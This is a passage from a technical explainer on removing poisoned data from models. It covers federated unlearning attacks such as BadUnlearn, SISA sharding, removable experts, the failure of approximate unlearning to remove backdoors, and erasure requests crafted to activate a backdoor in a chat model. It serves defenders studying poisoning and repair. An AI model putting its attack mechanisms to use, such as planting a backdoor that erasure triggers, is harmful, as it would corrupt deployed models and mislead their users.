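All three methods rely on the remaining clients, some of which may be malicious clients that the server has not found. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces BadUnlearn, an attack designed for this situation. Whenever the server requests real updates during the recovery, the undetected clients send updates that pull the new model back towards the poisoned one. They start from the poisoned model's weights, shift every weight by a small amount and adjust the size of the shift until the combined result is as close to the poisoned model as possible.

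Wang and colleagues report that the BadUnlearn attack corrupted existing recovery methods in experiments where the server had found and removed 20 of 100 clients, but a fifth of the remaining 80 were also malicious. Cao and colleagues had earlier found that FedRecover tolerates an incomplete list of malicious clients. The results probably differ because the undetected clients in the earlier tests mostly repeated their original attack, while BadUnlearn targets the recovery itself.

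Their defence, UnlearnGuard, also estimates updates from the stored history, but it checks each estimate against the same client's recent updates. If g₁ to g_r are those stored updates, it accepts the estimate ĝ when

max ‖ĝ − gⱼ‖ ≤ max ‖gⱼ − gₖ‖

The server accepts an estimated update only if it is no further from any stored update than the stored updates are from each other. If an estimate fails this check, the server asks the client for a real update. Malicious clients therefore have fewer chances to interfere than under FedRecover, which requests real updates on a fixed schedule.

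A second version of UnlearnGuard compares the estimate's direction with that of the stored updates and rescales the estimate to the usual size of the client's updates. As published, though, its condition sets an upper limit on how similar the directions may be, so it would accept an estimate that points the opposite way.

Wang and colleagues report that UnlearnGuard withstood the attack, but they tested it only on handwritten digits. Their proof that the recovered model stays close to a retrained one assumes that the server has found every malicious client, so it does not cover BadUnlearn. An undetected client's stored updates may also be poisoned, and an estimate that closely resembles them would pass UnlearnGuard's check. An operator who suspects that the list of malicious clients is incomplete would do better to trace several different mistakes before starting the recovery.

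### What secure aggregation rules out

Secure aggregation hides what each client sent, so none of the five methods works as designed with it. FLForensics, FedRecover and UnlearnGuard need that information for each client. FedUP and FAUN need only averages over the malicious clients, but the server has to separate those clients from the others to compute them, and it can't divide a sum into two groups after the round has ended.

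UTrace keeps the contributors' data hidden because the servers both train and trace on protected shares. However, an operator can't add it to an existing system of phones that send masked updates. The operator would have to replace that system with one in which a few servers train on everyone's data in encrypted form, and the overhead in the tests was already high with ten data owners.

Retraining from scratch also remains possible, since the server can leave the listed clients out of each new round without seeing anyone's update, but obtaining the list is difficult. The FLForensics score could partly solve this. Without the scaling to equal length, the score of a sum is the sum of the clients' scores, so the server could calculate how much a whole round contributed to the mistake and use this to choose which rounds' client lists to compare. With 1,000 clients per round, one attacker's effect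 might be undetectable among the others'. If the approach did work, it would also reveal something about each client that secure aggregation is supposed to hide.

The remaining option is to run FLForensics or FedRecover inside trusted hardware, which would release only the list of suspects or the repaired model.

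## Removing identified contributions and checking the result

The company in the chat-service example trained its model centrally and still has its log, so it has more ways to repair the model than the operator of a federated system. Suppose it has traced the false claim about wags to the attacker's 50 accounts and listed all 1,000 of their conversations. Its options depend on what it saved during training and how it divided the data beforehand.

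| Repair | Cost | Guarantee | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | The whole training run | Listed data has no influence, unless other data derives from it | The list and the remaining data |
| Return to a saved model | All training since that model | The same, if no listed data entered earlier | Also saved models and the order of the data |
| Retrain parts of a divided model | From one part to all of them | The same as retraining from scratch | Also the part that each contribution entered |
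| Switch off a module | Almost nothing | The same, if no other module learned from its data | The source behind each module |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually a small fraction of retraining | Usually none | The list or saved gradients, and often the remaining data |
| Filter the outputs | A check on every answer | None | An example of the fault |

The company can install a filter on the day it confirms the report and block answers that describe wags as real while it prepares a lasting repair. A simple filter will miss some forms of the claim, such as a bedtime story about a wag, and a strict one will also block the correct answer that no such animal exists. The company can use the blocked answers to find other prompts that produce the false claim. It has to switch the filter off when it tests the repaired model, or the filter may hide a remaining fault.

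### Returning to a saved model

The company trains on ratings after pretraining, so it can keep its pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, which usually take much less computation. If it updates the model every month and the attacker's first conversations arrived in March, it can return to February's model. Neither shortcut is safe if the attacker also planted text on websites that the company used for pretraining.

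Within a single training run, the computation saved by returning to a checkpoint depends on where the poisoned items fall. If the program shuffles the data and n poisoned items land at random positions in one pass, the earliest comes on average after a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the run. That is halfway through for one item but only 0.1% of the way through for 1,000, so the company would then have to repeat almost everything. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) also reports that returning to a checkpoint takes little computation when the unwanted data is concentrated late in the run, while a large, scattered set requires repeating nearly the whole run.

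The same paper describes a system that repeats training exactly. During the original run, the system writes a 32-byte log entry for each small group of examples processed together, along with an ordered list of the examples' identifiers. To remove some examples, it starts from a checkpoint and repeats the remaining steps without them, keeping every other example in its original place. The researchers tested the system on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each on a single processor, and reproduced the model's weights bit for bit. Exact repetition would be harder in a run spread over thousands of processors, where small differences in timing can change the order of calculations.

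A company that only wants to remove a false claim doesn't need to repeat training exactly, but doing so is a useful way to check its records. If it repeats the run with the poisoned data included and gets the original model, the log must be complete enough to reconstruct training. If it gets a different model, the log is missing something, and the company can't be sure that leaving out the listed conversations removes every use of them.

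### Dividing the data before training

A company can make later removals cheaper by training several separate models, each on its own part of the data. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, call this SISA training, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It works as follows:

1. The developer divides the data into S *shards*, with each item in only one.
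2. It trains one model per shard, and the models exchange no information.
3. It divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time, and saves the model before each addition.
4. To answer a query, all the models vote or the developer averages their predictions.

To remove an item, the developer retrains only the model for that item's shard, starting from the version saved before the item's slice was added. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining, because neither the saved version nor the other models learned from the item. With 20 shards, a single removal takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining. Slicing saves at most a third of the remaining work on average, because the developer has to repeat the later stages, which train on the most data.

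These savings shrink quickly when the developer has to remove data from many accounts. If K accounts fall into S shards at random, the expected number of affected shards is

S · (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

The term (1 − 1/S)ᴷ is the probability that none of the K accounts is assigned to a given shard. With 20 shards and the attacker's 50 accounts, it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so on average about 18.5 shards need retraining and the company saves less than a tenth of the work. If it had assigned conversations to shards individually, regardless of account, the 1,000 poisoned conversations would almost certainly affect all 20.

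If the company had linked the 50 accounts and put them in one shard, it would retrain one model on about 50,000 conversations, or 5% of the data. But it would have to link them before training, when nobody has reported a fault. Linking only some of the accounts helps little. If the company noticed that 12 of them used the same payment card and kept those together, the attacker would still have 39 separate groups, affecting about 17.3 shards. To halve the retraining, the company would have to reduce the 50 accounts to about 13 groups.

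Bourtoule and colleagues suggest a related strategy for ordinary deletion requests, placing data from people who are likely to make them in the same small shards. A company worried about poisoned data could do this with data from newly opened accounts. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this strategy may make a model less fair, because people from groups that a model treats badly may be more likely to withdraw their data.

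How the poisoned conversations are divided among the shards also affects whether the models' combined answer repeats the false claim. If all 1,000 are in one shard, one model out of 20 learns the claim and the other 19 can outvote it. If the accounts are spread at random, each model trains on about 50, which may be too few to teach it the claim. Bourtoule and colleagues did not study this. They exclude poisoning from their aims because repairing it doesn't require a guarantee as strict as theirs.

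The main disadvantage of sharding is lower accuracy, since each model learns from less data. With 20 shards and 50 slices, removing eight items from a dataset of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 39 items was only 1.36 times as fast, and the model's top five predictions included the correct label 19 percentage points less often. The researchers found that sharding saved time only when the number of removals was below about three times the number of shards.

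Starting every model from the same pretrained model reduces the loss of accuracy. In a test that did this with ten shards, accuracy on a set of 100 image classes fell by about four points. The chat company could do something similar by pretraining one model and dividing only the rated conversations. But it would have to run 20 models for every answer and combine their predictions for each token, which would be expensive for a service with many users.

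### Modules that a developer can leave out

Some recent language models give each data source its own part of the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on public text, then simulated seven data owners with collections such as news, code and Reddit posts. Each owner uses its own data to train an *expert*, a set of weights that can replace part of every layer, while the public model's weights stay fixed. The owners never share their data or train together.

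In each layer, a *router* scores the experts for the current token and combines the outputs of the best few:

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Mᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's internal representation, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and softmax turns the router's scores r(x) into weights. Each expert has its own row of numbers in the router. To leave out an owner's data, the developer deletes the owner's expert and its row, and the sum then includes only the remaining experts.

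The full model averaged 52.4 points on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. When Shi and colleagues left out the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Separate training lowered performance somewhat. In a smaller test with four data sources, the model averaged 47.8 points, while a model trained jointly on the same data, with about twice as much computation, averaged 51.5.

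The removal guarantee has a small gap in the version with the best results. After combining the experts, the researchers trained the router on public documents that resembled each owner's private data, and chose those documents with a classifier trained on the private data. An owner's data can therefore slightly influence the router rows that remain after the developer deletes that owner's expert. Skipping this router training closes the gap and lowers the average only to 51.3.

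A bigger problem for the chat company is that its sources are too small. Each owner trained its expert on 50 billion tokens, so the company could not give each of its 200,000 accounts its own expert. If it trained one expert on the whole chat log, it could remove the attack only by discarding all the honest conversations too.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, use much smaller units, treating each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Their models have a set of shared neurons and a pool of "sinks", only a few of which are active for each source. During training, information specific to one source collects in its sinks, and information common to many sources collects in the shared neurons. The developer removes a source by disabling its sinks, with no further training. The models matched a standard one on general language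 tasks.

That would be enough for 200,000 accounts, but Sybil accounts could exploit how these models separate information. If 50 accounts all repeat that wags exist, the claim is no longer specific to one source and may end up in the shared neurons, where disabling the accounts' sinks would not remove it. The company could avoid this by linking the accounts before training and treating them as one source.

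*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts after training, so that a developer can keep a full model for authorised users and release one without those experts. It sorts knowledge by topic instead of contributor, so even without account records, a developer could use it against a fault with a clear subject. But the developer has to actually remove the experts. *GRIP* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods for this type of model often just steer the router away from the experts that hold the information, and that someone with full access to the model can recover the information by forcing the model to use them.

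### How well approximate unlearning removes poison

Most existing models have no removable parts, so developers who want to avoid retraining have to adjust the finished weights. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether this works when the developer has found every poisoned example. They gave eight methods the complete list and up to 10% of the original training computation.

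They used four attacks. One makes a classifier mislabel a few chosen images. Another plants a backdoor, triggered by a word such as "Disney", in a language model that judges film reviews. A third lowers accuracy on all images. The fourth adds random noise to some examples, which does no noticeable harm but leaves a measurable trace in the model. The researchers tested an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs and a 355-million-parameter language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on 25,000 film reviews.

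None of the methods matched retraining across the attacks. The table shows the image classifier's accuracy after the attack on overall performance, for three amounts of poison.

| Repair | 750 poisoned images | 1,000 | 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 77.2% | 69.6% |
| Keep training on clean data | 87.7% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Keep training only the last layers | 71.2% | 72.7% | 63.8% |
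| Retrain only the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 50.7% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent on the poison | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Retrain the whole model | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the poisoned examples. Here it made the model useless, with an accuracy of 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. SCRUB trains the model to match its original outputs on clean data and to differ from them on poisoned data. The paper says SCRUB completely failed against this attack, but its figures show that SCRUB recovered much of the lost accuracy.

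Continued training on clean data did best in this table, but it typically failed against the random noise and the attacks aimed at particular images. Results on images also did not carry over to text. Gradient ascent reduced the effect of the noise and the targeted attack on the image classifier, but did not bring a similar improvement for GPT-2.

Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, obtained better results with a more obvious backdoor. They added a small patch to 5,000 of 50,000 images, labelled them all as one class and tested 23 removal methods, including full retraining and SISA. Most largely eliminated the backdoor with little loss of accuracy. All four methods taken from a 2023 unlearning competition failed, and with one of them the backdoor still worked 35% of the time.

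Two of those four were among the most effective when the researchers instead swapped the labels of 2,500 images, so a developer can't choose a method by its success against a different kind of poison. Running times ranged from less than a ten-thousandth of the time needed for retraining to eight times as long as retraining. One method, which saves the weight changes from each training step to reverse them later, needed 428 gigabytes for a small image classifier. SISA with five shards took 96.5% as long as retraining, and even before any removal its accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 93.2% for an ordinary model.

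### Why the known poison can remain in the model

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a method limited to only a few steps can't move them all the way back. They found this larger shift in a simple classifier trained on image features.

Their other explanation is that poison moves the weights in directions that clean data doesn't affect. A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is an ordinary feature and x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. For a squared loss, the gradient for the second weight is

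(prediction − correct answer) · x₂

Suppose poison has raised w₂ to 5. The trigger never appears in the clean data, so x₂ is always 0 and the gradient for w₂ is too. However long the developer trains on clean data, w₂ will stay at 5. If the developer instead retrains from scratch with w₂ starting at 0, w₂ stays at 0 for the same reason. Real networks share weights between features, so clean training often weakens a backdoor somewhat, but it may do so very slowly.

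Gradient ascent does change w₂, because it uses the poisoned examples, but raising a squared loss has no natural stopping point. Once w₂ moves away from 5, the loss and its gradient grow, so the steps get larger, and w₂ passes 0 and keeps going. A developer has to balance the ascent against training on clean data and stop at the right time, which is difficult without a retrained model for comparison.

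The most direct repairs therefore need examples of the poisoned data or, as in RELOAD, a saved gradient. In a test that did not involve poisoned data, Newatia and colleagues used RELOAD to remove information about chosen entities from Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. This took less than eight minutes and changed less than 7% of the weights.

Two papers from 2026 address backdoors in language models directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses weight orthogonalisation, a technique that stops a layer from producing a chosen pattern in the model's internal features. If the vector d, of length 1, represents the pattern and the matrix W contains the layer's weights, the usual change is

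W_new = W − d · dᵀW

In the two-weight example, this would mean setting w₂ to 0. In a large model, it is hard to find a pattern that carries the backdoor and little else. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) explores whether unlearning one backdoor could also help remove others whose triggers the developer does not know. If this works reliably, it would help developers who have identified only some of the poison. Goel and colleagues showed that a model retrained after such a partial removal can relearn the fault from the poison that remains.

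### Removal requests as a form of attack

A company that removes data on request gives attackers another way to interfere with its models. In *Hard to Forget* (2022), Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld describe an attacker who opens fake accounts, submits slightly altered data and then asks the company to erase it. The attacker aims to make removal take as much computation as possible.

Their target is a method for simple linear models that comes with a mathematical guarantee. When someone asks for erasure, the method uses an influence function to estimate the change Δw in the weights, then updates a limit β on the accumulated error:

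β_new = β_old + γ · ‖X‖ · ‖Δw‖ · ‖XΔw‖

X contains the features of the remaining data, and γ depends on how sharply the loss can curve. Random noise added during training hides small errors, so the result is almost indistinguishable from a retrained model. Once β exceeds a set value, the noise can no longer hide the errors and the company has to retrain from scratch.

Marchant and colleagues alter the attacker's examples so that erasing them raises β as much as possible. They cite earlier work in which retraining took about 1,000 times as long as one quick update and could be put off for up to 10,000 updates. At those rates, retraining adds about 10% to the average time per removal. If an attacker could force the company to retrain after every tenth request, that average would rise about a hundredfold. The company can limit the damage by deleting the raw data promptly and repairing the model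 for many requests at once.

An erasure request can also activate a backdoor. Suppose an attacker uses 50 accounts to reward a false answer whenever a rare phrase appears and another 50 to reward the correct answer to the same prompts. The two sets of ratings roughly cancel out, so the model passes its tests. The attacker then asks the company to erase the conversations with correct answers. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) tested an attack of this type on five unlearning methods and found that the backdoor became more effective after unlearning. Full retraining would not prevent the attack, because the false answers would remain in the data without the correct ones to offset them.

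The company may still have a legal duty to erase the data. Before erasing it, the company can search the log for other conversations with the same rare phrase. Afterwards, it can test the new model as thoroughly as any other release.

Someone could ask the company to remove data that isn't theirs by impersonating a contributor, or by reporting honest conversations as poison because they dislike what the model learned from them. If the company acted on a false report about the examples that teach its model to refuse dangerous requests, it would remove a safety measure. *GRIP* acknowledges that unlearning methods could be misused to remove safety behaviour and leave harmful abilities intact. The company should therefore require anyone who wants their own data erased to show that it is theirs, and anyone who reports another person's data as harmful to point to a fault that the company can reproduce.

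### Testing the repaired model

The company should write its tests before it starts the repair and withhold some of them from the staff doing the repair, so that they can't adjust the model specifically to pass them. The tests should include the exact prompt from the user's report and many variants, such as paraphrases, translations, multiple-choice questions, and longer tasks in which the claim might appear. If the company knows the trigger, it should also test parts of it and similar phrases.

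Chat models choose their words partly at random, so each prompt needs repeated trials. If the false claim appears in none of n independent answers, the company can be 95% confident that the claim's true rate on such prompts is below about 3/n. After 300 answers without the claim, the limit is 1%. A model that still makes the claim once in 1,000 answers would pass this test 74% of the time. The calculation applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, so it provides no evidence about untested triggers.

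The right target for the fault rate is sometimes above zero. In the backdoor test by Li and colleagues, even the retrained model put about 10% of patched images in the attacker's class, because a tenth of the images belonged there. Shi and colleagues found that a model that had never seen a collection of mathematical documents could reproduce 0.1% of them from their opening words. To find the normal rate, the company needs a comparison model that didn't learn from the poison.

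The best way to check a repaired model is to compare it with a model retrained without the listed data, ideally several times, because two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave differently. But a company that could afford to retrain its full-size model could simply release the retrained version, so approximate unlearning is most attractive when retraining is too expensive. In that case, the company can test the repair method on a smaller model that it can afford to retrain, or compare the repaired model with one from before the attack. Both checks are imperfect, because a small model may not learn the same backdoors and an older model differs in other ways.

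Researchers often check unlearning with a *membership inference* test, which estimates whether an example was in the training data, usually from how low the model's loss on it is. The results can mislead in both directions. When Li and colleagues retrained a classifier without 1,000 images of one class, it still labelled 93.4% of them correctly because it had learned from similar images. When they instead applied SSD, the method that shrinks selected weights, the classifier got all of them wrong. Some membership tests scored this as perfect forgetting, but accuracy on other images had fallen from 93.2% to 82.4%.

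In the opposite direction, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of their eight methods passed a standard membership test, while the random noise revealed that traces remained. To use this noise test, the developer adds a random pattern ξ with standard deviation ε to some training examples and keeps a copy of each pattern. After the repair, it calculates how strongly each unaltered example's gradient g lines up with its pattern:

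I = (g · ξ) / (ε · ‖g‖)

Here g measures how the loss would change if the developer altered the input. If the model retains no trace of the patterns, I has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. In one test with 750 marked images, the average was 0.35 away from zero before unlearning and 0.23 away afterwards. The average of 750 independent values should normally be within about 0.04 of zero, so 0.23 is strong evidence that the removal was incomplete, although a shift that small would mean almost nothing for a single image.

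The company could mark some of its own harmless examples in this way before training and later use them to rehearse a removal. A successful rehearsal would not prove that the same method had removed an attacker's poison, because different poisons leave different traces. Membership tests and noise tests cover only the listed data, so a model can pass them and still contain a backdoor from an account the company never found.

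Small changes to the input can expose further differences. *The Unseen Threat* (2026), which focuses on slightly altered versions of the forgotten examples, reports that repaired and retrained models can remain distinguishable even when all the data was clean. The company could also train the repaired model and a never-poisoned one on a few poisoned conversations. If the repaired model learns the false claim much faster, it probably retains some of what it learned from the attacker.

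The repair may also have damaged specific abilities in ways that a broad average hides. Besides running general tests, the company should check related subjects, such as questions about real but obscure animals, and confirm that the model still refuses dangerous requests. With more update steps, for example, the noisy version of continued training removed more of the poison from image classifiers but lowered the language model's accuracy by ten percentage points.

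Finally, the company has to test other models that learned from the poison indirectly, which it can identify from the parents field in its provenance records. It should start with the reward model, because its scores will be used to train the next chat model. Models trained on the old chat model's answers need their own tests, and so do copies that customers have fine-tuned. A customer's copy may have a different trigger threshold or new safety training, so it could still fail even if the company's model passes. The company can send those customers the test prompts and the repaired weights, but they will have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version.
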